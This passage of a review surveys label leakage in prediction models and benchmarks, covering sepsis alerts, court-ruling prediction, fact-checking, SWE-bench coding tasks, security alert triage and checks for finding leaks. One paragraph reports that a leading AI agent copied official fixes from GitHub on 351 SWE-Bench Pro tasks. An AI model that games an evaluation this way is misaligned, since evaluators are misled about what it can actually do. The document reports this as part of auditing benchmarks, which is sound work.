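A model that detects sepsis before its formal onset may still not detect it before a doctor would. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, while the median lead in the study by Tuttle and colleagues was two hours. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward, but an alert two hours before the formal onset could still come well after a good clinician first suspected sepsis.

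### Looking over clinicians' shoulders

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, argue that the problem goes well beyond sepsis. They separate medical record entries that reflect a clinician's choice, such as the decision to order an unusual test, from those that describe the patient, such as the test's result. Earlier research on white blood cell counts found that, on average, patients with abnormal counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose normal counts came from tests done at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, and that concern can be more predictive than the test result.

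To test how well clinicians' choices predict outcomes on their own, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on hospital charges from the first day of a stay, along with basic facts about the patient and the admission. The charges list tests, drugs and services but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The data covered 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The models' AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models using full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores like these may be relying on clinicians' own judgments, and that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should have to outperform models trained on the charges.

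The benchmark is useful, but similar scores don't prove that two models make their predictions in the same way. The full-record models used data from different hospitals and patients. For deaths, they also ranked 5% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 11%, a large improvement. Much of the charge models' performance came from basic facts about patients and admissions, before any charges were added.

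Their more practical warning is about doctors acting on the output. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, orders no longer mean what they did in the training data. The inequality about extra information fails in this situation because the meaning of F has changed.

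Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues do not want to discard models that base their predictions on clinicians' choices. They think these models could help hospitals plan staffing and beds, where it doesn't matter that a doctor already knows about each patient. They also suggest comparing these models with ones that work directly from scans, since a disagreement could reveal that either the doctor or the scan model has missed something.

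### Nurses' concern as an input

Other researchers deliberately build on the same observation. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes CONCERN, a warning system based on how nurses document their patients. It tracks how often nurses record vital signs or add comments, and whether they do so at unusual times, but ignores the values of the vital signs. It also uses the content of nursing notes and whether a nurse withheld a scheduled drug. Nurses document their concerns throughout the record, but colleagues rarely look at these entries.

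Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two standard warning scores based on vital signs. With all three in one statistical model, a high CONCERN rating multiplied the hazard (the rate at which bad outcomes occur) by 6.69, against 1.74 and 1.59 for high ratings on the standard scores. Some of that advantage may be circular, because the outcomes included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Staff decide on both, and a worried nurse may well be the one who calls.

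A randomized trial provides stronger evidence because it measured deaths, which do not depend on anyone's judgement. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) assigned hospital units in two US health systems to see the CONCERN rating or continue with usual care. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in the units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which could mean that doctors acted on warnings they would otherwise have missed.

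The trial is hard to reconcile with a rule against all fields that record somebody's judgement. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Masking every trace of them would remove nearly all of the system's input. The trial does not show that nurses' behavior is a better input than vital signs, however, because no unit received a competing alert.

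### What the output adds

A direct test of whether an alert adds value is to look at patients whom staff do not yet suspect. The alert adds information only if, among patients about whom staff have the same suspicion, those with an alert have a different risk of the outcome from those without one.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) came close to this test. The model used the short note a nurse writes when a patient arrives, plus vital signs and other basic data. The researchers divided the patients with sepsis by whether staff had ordered a sepsis screen or a blood culture within 30 minutes of that first assessment. The model flagged 97.5% of those with an early order and 76% (1,635 of 2,150) of those without one. The note contains a nurse's judgement, but the model still found many cases on which nobody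 had yet acted. Some doctors may have been about to act anyway, and only 18% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The two views differ on whether the output adds to what the people who filled in the field already knew. When a culture order triggers a sepsis alert, the doctor who receives the alert has usually placed the order, so the order alone gives that doctor no new information. A nurse may also learn nothing new from a CONCERN rating based on the nurse's own extra checks, but the rating also reaches a doctor who has not read the nurse's entries.

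## How often inputs contain the answer

How much this disagreement matters in practice depends on how common leaking fields are, which can be measured in three ways. In medicine and law, researchers have measured what share of published models had a leaking field among their inputs. In a few datasets, mostly of software bugs, they have measured what share of records contain such a field. Nobody appears to have measured what share of models in real use depend on one.

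The shares of studies, records and deployed systems affected by a leak can differ widely. Suppose ten teams test their models on the same dataset, and 3% of its records give away the answer. The leak affects all ten studies, but if none of the models is put into use, it affects no deployed systems.

### Court rulings

The worst published figure comes from law. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) actually did so. In many of the others, the model received the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict.

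Fewer than 93% of the papers may have had a leak, because "many" of the other 159 doesn't mean all of them. Finding the verdict in a finished judgment can be useful, as coding a finished crash report can, but it isn't prediction. Kapoor and colleagues report much lower accuracy for the few papers that did predict decisions.

The judge writes the facts section of a judgment as well as the ruling, so a researcher who deletes only the ruling may not fix the problem. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Fact Prediction* that a judge determines the facts from the evidence both sides submit, and usually settles them only on reaching a judgment. Someone deciding whether to sue can't know them yet.

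In one case, a landlord and a tenant who owned a restaurant disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out. The tenant's evidence pointed to May 31 and the landlord's to a date in July. The judge found that the tenant had not left before July 7 and therefore owed the rent for June. A model given this finding has little left to predict about the June rent.

Liu and colleagues used 657 Chinese civil cases to measure how much the judge's facts help models predict rulings. The models predicted whether the court would support each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time with the judge's facts and 50.7% with the parties' evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 56.4% of the time with the judge's facts and 50.8% with the evidence. Two smaller models built for legal work gained nothing on average from the leak in the judge's facts.

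The gain also varied between cases. For GPT-4o it was about 11 points when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only about 1 point when both sides had. If the judge's facts helped mainly by settling conflicts between the two sides, as in the restaurant case, the pattern should be the reverse. The average gain of about five points is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from case details that the evidence lists left out, which would not be a leak. But Liu and colleagues had to extract those lists from the written judgments, so the lists may contain hindsight too, and the original filings might have produced a larger gap.

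In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with 14,582 cases from the UK Employment Tribunal. They had GPT-4 extract short statements of the facts and claims from each judgment, and they call the task prediction because they left out explicit information about the outcome. But the statements still come from a judge's summary of what the two sides said, so they are hindsight text. Xie and colleagues also asked two legal researchers to predict the outcomes as a benchmark for the models, but this comparison can't expose a leak because the researchers read the same statements.

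The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to use only documents from before the decision. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this for 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Their model predicted anew at every filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. The model could look up similar cases, but only those that had ended before the current one began. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

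The forecasts were right for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement. The AUROC ranged from 0.74 for settlements to 0.81 for plaintiff wins. A simpler model that did not use the text of the filings or the histories of the judges and law firms was right 58% of the time. About one forecast in twenty gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95–97% of those were correct. The 61% is not directly comparable with the accuracy in older papers, because most of them used only two possible outcomes.

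The input still contained some of the judge's own decisions, such as earlier rulings on part of the case. Lera and colleagues included these deliberately, following the decision-time rule, because a lawyer would know about them. There is also some evidence that late filings did not simply give away the result. Among cases of the same length, the forecasts did not become more certain as more documents arrived, as they should have if the last few filings had revealed the outcome.

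### Evidence from the article that gives the verdict

Automated fact-checking has a similar problem. Researchers usually build datasets from claims that professional fact-checkers have already judged, then collect evidence for a model to use. Some of that evidence can come from the article where a fact-checker gave the verdict.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, set two requirements for a realistic dataset. The evidence must be enough to refute a false claim and must not come from an existing fact-checking article. None of the datasets they surveyed met both. They also showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on leaked evidence.

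It is hard to meet both requirements at once because often nothing published contradicts a new false claim until a fact-checker writes about it. Removing the fact-checker's article can then remove the only useful evidence. The earlier finding that a date filter left 54% of AVeriTeC claims with no evidence fits this explanation. But that percentage counts claims without older evidence, so it can't be used to estimate how many claims had a leak.

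### Bug reports that state the fix

The most detailed counts come from software repair. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 2,294 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes the tests from the original fix.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 code changes written by a GPT-4 agent that then topped the benchmark's leaderboard. All 251 had passed their tests. In 82 cases (32.7%), the issue or the comments below it already stated the solution. One issue, from a mathematics library, included the exact code needed.

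The 32.7% is a share of the issues the agent solved, and the share among all issues could be much lower. If s is the share of all issues that state the fix, a is how often the agent solves those issues and b is how often it solves the others, then

share of solved issues that state the fix = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

Suppose that 20% of all issues state the fix, and that the agent solves 20% of those but only 10% of the rest. The formula gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08), so 33% of the agent's successes would come from issues that state the fix. These solve rates are invented, but they would give the agent an overall score of 12%, close to its actual 12.47%.

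The figures for two smaller versions of the benchmark are ambiguous. Aleithan and colleagues found 18 leaks in SWE-bench Lite and 37 in SWE-bench Verified, which they report as about 33% of the issues the agent solved in each. But they also describe reviewing all the issue reports in both sets. If the 18 and 37 are the only leaks among all 300 and 500 issues, the rates are 6% and 7.4%.

They also treat the comments as part of the input. A fix stated only in the comments was not a leak for a system that saw just the issue itself, and the count of 82 doesn't separate these fixes from those stated in the issue.

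Aleithan and colleagues recalculated the agent's score without the 82 leaked solutions and another 78 changes that passed only because the tests were weak. The score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower score probably underestimates the agent's ability, since the agent might have solved some of the 82 issues even if they hadn't stated the fix.

Ordinary bug reports contain hints too. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared 199 issues from SWE-bench Verified with 199 issues from the same projects that are not in the benchmark, matched by date, length and the size of the fix. Of the benchmark issues, 63 (31.7%) named a file that the fix changed, and so did 57 (28.6%) of the ordinary ones. People who report bugs often say where they think the problem is. A programmer who picks up the report gets the same help, so hiding the file name would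 make the test harder than the programmer's job.

The file name is the whole answer if a model only has to locate the bug, but only part of the answer if the model has to repair it. When the researchers removed every pair in which either issue named the file, GPT-4.1 still listed a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the ordinary ones. The gap could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from −3 to +23 points.

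SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, is different because people wrote its instructions with the finished fix available. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited its 731 public tasks. An AI agent compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the original solution, and 23 engineers then checked every suspected defect from this and a second audit. Leaked details of the tests or the solution were the main defect in 22 tasks (3.0%). The true number of leaks may be a little higher, because each task counts only under its main defect. The engineers rejected another 26 claims of leakage.

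In one task, the instruction told the agent to change the error handling around a particular decryption call. The repaired instruction states only which errors the program must report. Throughout, the engineers followed the rule that an instruction must state any behavior the tests check, but not how the original programmer achieved it.

The opposite defect was far more common. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instruction never mentioned, so a reasonable solution could fail. Cutting details from an instruction to avoid leaks can cause this defect. The 3.0% doesn't show progress from the 32.7% in SWE-bench, because the 3.0% is a share of all tasks and the 32.7% is a share of solved ones.

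An agent with network access can also find the answer outside its instructions, so its input is in effect everything it can open. Before the audit's final round, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 tasks it no longer solved are about five times the number whose instructions leaked the answer.

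Dan and colleagues therefore cut off the network and removed the project history where an agent could find the fix. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the cleaned benchmark. The model may have memorized some fixes during training, but leaks in the input can explain very little of that score.

Other agent benchmarks leak through the software around the model. Yang, Qin and colleagues also checked nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. They confirmed that test tasks, reference answers or similar material had entered the prompts, examples or another part of the pipeline in four of them, though in one case only in an older version. They don't estimate how many tasks this affected or how much it raised the scores.

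### Security alerts

Security software monitors logs and network traffic and raises an alert whenever something matches one of its rules. Most alerts are harmless, so analysts triage them, deciding which to investigate. Models now do some of this work. An alert could reveal its label through the name of the rule or threat, an internet address or a file name, but no audit seems to have counted how often this happens in the common datasets.

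Some published tables still allow a rough check. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a company network. The rules that raised the alerts separate attacks from harmless activity almost perfectly.

| Rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error (code 400) | 187 | 0 |
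| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| General intrusion alert | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Antivirus update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A lookup table that flagged only the first two rules would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score would be 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5), or 0.989. The best system in the study, a team of agents designed by Tsegai and colleagues, scored 0.958, and five standard approaches scored between 0.371 and 0.744.

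The agents did see the rule, since each began with the alert record, and a worked example in the study includes the rule number. But nobody had trained them on labeled alerts, so they had no way to know that a 400 error always meant an attack in this dataset. The standard approaches probably didn't guess it, since each missed at least 40.4% of the attacks.

The perfect split is therefore mainly a danger for models that learn from this data. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted their system's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, so the pattern could have influenced it slightly. But the system also scored 0.927 on a second recording with different attacks, so that influence is unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

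The rule also isn't a leaking field in the strict sense, because it uses only the log entry, which is available before anyone has judged whether there is an attack. A 400 error means only that the server rejected a faulty request, and a real company would presumably see many harmless ones. Like the patient ID numbers in the breast cancer contest, the rule reveals the answer because of how the dataset was assembled.

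Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, removed some revealing wording from their benchmark of security investigations. One original question revealed that a port scan (a search for open connections on a computer) had taken place by asking which address carried it out. The new version first asks whether there is any evidence of a scan. They also gave files such as "steal.pcap" neutral names like "capture.pcap" to keep models from recalling published solutions, but the old name also hints at what happened. They don't report how many of the original questions or file names gave something away.

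In the benchmark's 135 triage tasks, the model sees the text of the alert, which may report a port scan. The text doesn't reveal the answer, because the model has to decide whether the alert is correct, and 80 of the 135 are false alarms. The traffic might reveal more. One of the two sources stores harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so a detail as simple as an address could show which recording an alert came from, though nobody has reported testing this.

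For other systems, it is hard to establish what inputs the model received. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list their triage system's inputs as the protocol, address, port, message content, process and file hash (a fingerprint of a file). The list does not include the name of the threat, which the system has to predict. But in discussing damaged logs, they write that the system relies on addresses, ports and signatures. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known attack, and its label can include the attack's name.

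The system identified the risk level correctly for 94.2% of alerts. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% on a separate dataset without further training. The drop may have occurred because the system had learned addresses or file hashes peculiar to the original data, but the second dataset also contained different kinds of attack, which could also explain it.

### Log lines that only look revealing

A field can also look like a leak when it carries almost no information. For example, when a large online service breaks down, engineers search its logs for the component that caused the problem, and some now give the logs to a language model. To keep the input short, existing software selects log lines that contain words such as "error" or "failure", which may seem to identify the faulty component.

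Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, checked how often this selection picks out lines when nothing is wrong. They used ten days of records from a banking system with 136 deliberately created incidents, and divided the time outside the incidents into ten-minute windows. Four of the system's servers write a line containing "Allocation Failure" whenever they perform a routine memory cleanup. The software flagged these lines in 82–87% of the windows without a fault. The server that wrote the lines was the cause in only 8–15% of the incidents where they appeared.

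Some measurements were just as misleading. The software flagged one server's memory use, which rises and falls every five minutes, as abnormal in 97% of fault-free windows. The failed component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest abnormality score in only 8%.

These signals often misled a small language model. In 76% of the 640 diagnosis attempts that Lee and colleagues examined, it justified its choice by the size of the abnormality score. The larger models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also struggled, giving fully correct answers to only about 10.5% of incidents across three such datasets. If the selected lines revealed the answer, these scores should have been much higher.

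A more convincing leak in the same study comes from the examples that researchers add to a prompt to show a model what to do. Adding a correct diagnosis of a different incident helped the small model mostly when the example named the component that was also at fault in the new incident. The example could supply the answer without teaching the model how to diagnose incidents.

Lee and colleagues dealt with the misleading lines by telling the model how often each signal appears in normal operation. Together with extra training, this raised a small model's accuracy on the banking data to 48.7%, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system. Checking these frequencies would also help anyone looking for leaks, because a search for words like "failure" would have marked the cleanup lines as suspicious even though they are little help in identifying the faulty server.

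### The rates side by side

The rates below come from different kinds of count, so a higher number doesn't mean that an area has a worse problem.

| Domain | Leaking or revealing field | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital predictions | Diagnosis codes from the same stay | Studies predicting an outcome within the stay | 40.2% |
| Court decisions | Text of the finished judgment, in many cases | Papers claiming to predict decisions | 12 of 171 (7%) actually did |
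| Fact-checking | Evidence from the article with the verdict | Claims | No rate established |
| Software repair, SWE-bench | Solution stated in the issue or comments | Issues solved by one agent | 82 of 251 (32.7%) |
| Software repair, SWE-bench Verified | Name of a file to fix | Issues | 63 of 199 (31.7%); ordinary issues 57 of 199 (28.6%) |
| Software repair, SWE-Bench Pro | Test or solution details in the instruction | Tasks | 22 of 731 (3.0%) |
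| Agent benchmarks | Test material in the pipeline | Benchmark setups | 4 of 9 |
| Security alerts | Rule that fired only on attacks | Attack alerts in one dataset | 220 of 225 (97.8%) |
| Service failures | "Allocation Failure" line, a false lead | Windows without a fault | 82–87% |
| Deployed decision support | Any | Systems in use | Not measured |

Sepsis alerts are the best-studied deployed case, but most of that evidence concerns two versions of one company's product, so it can't show what share of deployed systems depend on a leaking field. To estimate that share, researchers would need a list of deployed systems to sample from. For each sampled system, they would need to know what inputs it receives, when each input becomes available and who sees the result. These details can be hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies selling tools for decisions about people, such as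 whether to grant bail, often claim that the tools' workings are a trade secret.

Rates from published studies are a poor guide to rates in deployed systems, because deployment changes which leaks persist. A model that depends on discharge codes will probably do badly on live patients, whose codes haven't been recorded yet, and the hospital may notice and withdraw it. But a model that relies on test orders, which reflect what a doctor already suspects, can keep producing accurate scores for years without anyone noticing a fault. Leaks from later events may therefore be rarer in deployed systems than in studies, while leaks from people's earlier judgements could be just as common.

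## Finding leaks by examining the data

A team can't tell from the rates in published studies whether its own dataset leaks, so it has to check. Five checks need only the data and some simple models. The team can trace where each field came from, search the text for the answer, predict the answer from one field at a time, rank the fields by importance, and ask a language model whether the text states the answer. Tracing comes first because it settles whether a field leaks. The other checks mostly find fields that nobody thought to trace carefully.

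### Where each field came from

For every input field, the team records who or what produced it, when the system stored it, whether anyone could change it later, and what the person who wrote it already knew about the answer. The team then compares the storage time with the decision time.

Choosing which time to use can be difficult. Albu and colleagues list five times for a single laboratory test: when the doctor orders it, when a nurse is due to take the sample, when the nurse takes it, when a preliminary result appears and when the laboratory confirms the final result. A positive result for bacteria often arrives more than a day after the sample is taken. Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of the result for an input, but the time of the sample for calculating the outcome, because the sample time reflects when the patient was ill.

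A stored timestamp can also be the time of the last edit, and most hospital systems keep no full history of edits. A value with an early timestamp is therefore fairly safe, but one with a late timestamp may be a false alarm. For example, a note written on Monday will have Thursday's timestamp if its author corrected a typo on Thursday. Some fields have no timestamp. Albu and colleagues suggest treating diagnosis codes as if they arrived at the end of the stay. The MIMIC databases have no log of changes to these codes, as Ramadan and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*.

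Checking timestamps catches records of later events but misses early judgements about the outcome. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, predicted which of 1,956 spine-surgery patients would go home the day after their operation; 438 did. They filtered the notes by timestamp, but notes from the day of surgery still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" because the people writing them were already planning the discharge. A team checking for leaks therefore needs to ask what the writer knew as well as when they wrote the note.

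The filter may itself have added a clue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, it kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, it removed notes from the day before discharge onward, which would leave several days of notes for someone who stayed a week. The study elsewhere describes its input as notes from the day of surgery, so the model may never have received the later ones. If it did, each one would reveal that the patient had not yet gone home, much as the length of the record did in the Duke sepsis model.

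Cho and colleagues also trained models on coded data without the notes. These models reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 and relied mainly on procedure codes and demographics, which Cho and colleagues consider clinically plausible. But according to Albu and colleagues, hospitals typically assign procedure codes after discharge. The codes may still leak nothing, because the surgeon knows the planned operation in advance, but a team would want to confirm that they match the plan and don't include anything that happened later.

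### Searching for the answer

The next step is to search the text for the answer, including its synonyms, abbreviations and codes. In a companion study, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the same researchers searched for stems such as "discharge", "dispo" and "dc", and phrases such as "within 24 hours" and "by morning". This takes almost no effort and catches answers that are stated outright, such as a statute named in the description of a legal case.

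Some matches are false alarms because the word reveals nothing about the answer. "Tomorrow" might refer to a blood test, so the researchers counted it only near words such as "go home" or "leave". In a medical note, "dc" can also mean that a doctor discontinued a drug, and a search for "pneumonia" will find "no sign of pneumonia". Comparing how often a word appears with each answer can help identify false alarms. If "tomorrow" appears in 30% of the notes for each group of patients, it probably doesn't reveal much.

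A search for listed words misses other clues to the answer, such as the patient numbers in the breast cancer contest. Lasko and colleagues give a subtler example from sepsis data. In their example, as in the Duke study, only the records of patients without sepsis run to the end of the stay. Patients usually come off a ventilator near discharge, so a record that mentions this suggests that the patient never had sepsis.

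### Testing one field at a time

A single-field baseline can find clues that leak the answer. The team gives a simple model only one field and compares its score with guessing. The patient number, the length of the record and the number of notes are all worth testing this way, even if nobody intended them as inputs.

The method became well known in 2018 through datasets for language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to answer. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reported that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a large dataset of this kind. Guessing is right about a third of the time. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in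 Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) reported the same problem in several other datasets.

The leak came from how people wrote the sentences. Workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. Because they wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, the hypothesis is a leaking field even though it never states the label.

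A small invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 surgery patients go home the next day. The phrase "home tomorrow" appears in the notes of 176 of them, and in the notes of 78 of the other 780. A model that predicts discharge whenever it sees the phrase correctly identifies 80% of the patients who leave and 90% of those who stay, so

AUROC = (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

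Its accuracy is (176 + 702) / 1,000 = 87.8%, but predicting that everybody stays would already be right 78% of the time.

Suppose another field records whether the operation was minor, and this is true of 176 patients who leave and 78 who stay. Its AUROC is also 0.85. But a minor operation is a reason for going home early, while the phrase repeats what the surgeon has already decided. The two fields have identical counts, so no calculation on those counts can show which one is the leak, and the team has to trace where each one came from.

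*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that runs this check on tables of medical data. It flags any field for which 2 × |AUROC − 0.5| is at least 0.9, which means an AUROC of at least 0.95, or at most 0.05 if the field predicts in the opposite direction. In simulations where the other inputs had no real connection to the outcome, the software flagged a slightly blurred copy of the answer in all 50 datasets that contained one, and flagged nothing in the datasets without leaks. It never flagged two weaker leaks, the average outcome for each patient and the average for each laboratory batch.

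The cutoff is high enough to miss serious leaks. In a test on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, Korkmaz added three leaking fields, which together raised a model's AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810. The strongest, which was the answer with a lot of random noise added, scored 0.540 (equivalent to an AUROC of 0.77), too low for the software to flag. But the best real gene scored only 0.167, a gap that anyone reading the ranking would have noticed. Comparing fields with each other therefore seems more useful than relying on a fixed cutoff.

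The software also tests whether a model's predictions match the real labels better than they match shuffled labels. In simulated data with no leak but a real connection between inputs and outcome, this test was positive 84.2% of the time, so a positive result isn't evidence of a leak.

### Two administrative fields in a dropout study

Sometimes the first sign of a leak is a score that is too good. In *When Administrative Networks Fail*, Paz (2025) used records from the first three semesters of 1,343 civil engineering students at a public university in Argentina to predict which of them would drop out. The first models had an F1 score and an AUROC of exactly 1.00 on every group of students held back for testing. Paz considered this virtually impossible with such noisy data and began an audit.

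The audit looked for fields with an unusually strong link to dropout and compared the dropout rate for each of their values. One field, *Cursando*, recorded whether a student was still enrolled after the three semesters. None of the students still enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others. Another, *Egreso*, recorded whether the student had graduated. Both fields describe events after decision time.

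The published figures make it possible to estimate how well each field would have done alone. The accuracy, precision and recall of the corrected model imply that about 58% of the students dropped out. If the dropouts are 89.3% of the students no longer enrolled, then of every 100 students:

| What happened | Students (approximate) | Still enrolled? | Graduated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 58 | No | No |
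| Graduated | 7 | No | Yes |
| Still studying | 35 | Yes | No |

The enrollment field flags all 58 dropouts and correctly rules out 35 of the 42 other students, so its AUROC is about (1 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.92. The graduation field rules out only 7 of the 42, for an AUROC of about 0.58. Neither would reach bioLeak's cutoff of 0.95. Together, however, they determine the answer for every student, because a student who has neither graduated nor stayed enrolled has dropped out by definition. Testing one field at a time can miss a leak that is complete only when a model combines two fields. Here the enrollment field would still have stood out in a ranking, but the graduation field could easily have been missed.

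Paz removed both fields, rebuilt the dataset and retrained the models. The F1 score fell to 0.941 and the AUROC to 0.978. Paz calls these levels realistic, but they are still very high for predicting dropout from three semesters of records.

Another reason for doubt is that the new model's most important field was the date of the student's last activity. Its importance was 0.207, about three times that of the next field, the date of last re-enrollment. In discussing the results, Paz names grades and progress through key courses as the main predictors and doesn't mention either date. If the university's system updates the last-activity date for as long as a student remains, an old date means that the student has left. Paz states that every input stops at the end of the third semester, and if so, the date is legitimate. A team could settle this in minutes by checking whether any of the dates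 fall after that semester.

### Ranking fields by importance

Ranking a model's inputs by importance can reveal leaking fields that nobody suspected, as with the last-activity date. SHAP, a widely used method, splits each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. An input's importance is the average size of its contributions over many records. Because the model uses all its inputs together, this check can also expose fields that leak only in combination, such as enrollment and graduation.

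Ranking fields by their importance to a trained model can miss a leak when several fields carry the same information, because the importance may be split among them so that each looks unimportant. The ranking also depends on what that particular model has learned. The typical false alarm is a strong, legitimate predictor, which should rank high anyway.

Cho and colleagues used SHAP to find revealing words in their surgery notes. "Discharge" and "dc" were among the words that contributed most to predictions that a patient would go home. The team flagged a word only if it ranked near the top and was also on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand. This reduces false alarms but gives up the method's main advantage, because it misses any revealing word that nobody thought to list, however high the word ranks.

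Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the language they flagged as leakage may reflect legitimate planning. For example, a clinician might note that a patient will probably go home if the pain stays under control. This describes the surgeon's plan, but it also contains information about the patient's recovery.

### The chest examination in a pediatric study

In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) combined a word search with an importance ranking. They used the records of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital, and their models chose between four diagnoses: wheeze, upper respiratory tract infection, bronchopneumonia and bronchitis.

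They first removed fields that could reveal the diagnosis, such as discharge summaries. They also removed timestamps to protect privacy, so no one can check from the remaining data when staff stored each field. They then replaced the names of the four diagnoses, including variants and abbreviations, with a neutral placeholder throughout the text.

Shetty and colleagues then trained a model and ranked its inputs with SHAP. The written findings of the chest examination were unusually important. When the researchers read these findings, they saw phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds", and concluded that the field was leaking the diagnosis. They trained the final models without it. The most accurate one was right for 85.8% of the held-back children, and the highest AUROC was 0.971. They give no score for models trained with the field included, so the size of the leak is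 unknown.

The word search should have caught "wheeze present", because "wheeze" was on the list of words to replace. Shetty and colleagues don't explain why it still appeared. The replacement may have failed in that field, or they may have been reading the original text. Either way, a team that masks words should search the masked text again before training on it.

Also, probably only part of the field was a leak. Wheeze is a whistling sound that a doctor hears while listening to the chest, before deciding on a diagnosis. In this dataset it is also the name of a diagnosis, so the finding comes close to stating the answer. But bronchial breath sounds are ordinary evidence of pneumonia. The final models recognized only 18–27% of the bronchitis cases, and Shetty and colleagues suggest that findings from listening to the chest might help. They had removed those findings, so dropping the whole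 field probably lost some useful information.

Another leak may remain after both steps. The models still separated wheeze from the other diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.998. The most important inputs included age, breathing rate, oxygen level and serum bicarbonate (a blood measurement), and Shetty and colleagues consider these clinically sensible. But the formula they give for filling in missing measurements uses the average among children with the same diagnosis. If their code does this, each filled-in value contains information about the child's diagnosis.

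The formula may only be a notation error, since nobody could apply it to a new child whose diagnosis is unknown. But a word search would miss such a leak, and a ranking topped by sensible measurements would look reassuring. A team could check for it by testing how well bicarbonate alone predicts the diagnosis, first with the filled-in values included and then only on the children who had the blood test. Shetty and colleagues warn that SHAP cannot prove a dataset is free of leaks.

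### Asking a language model

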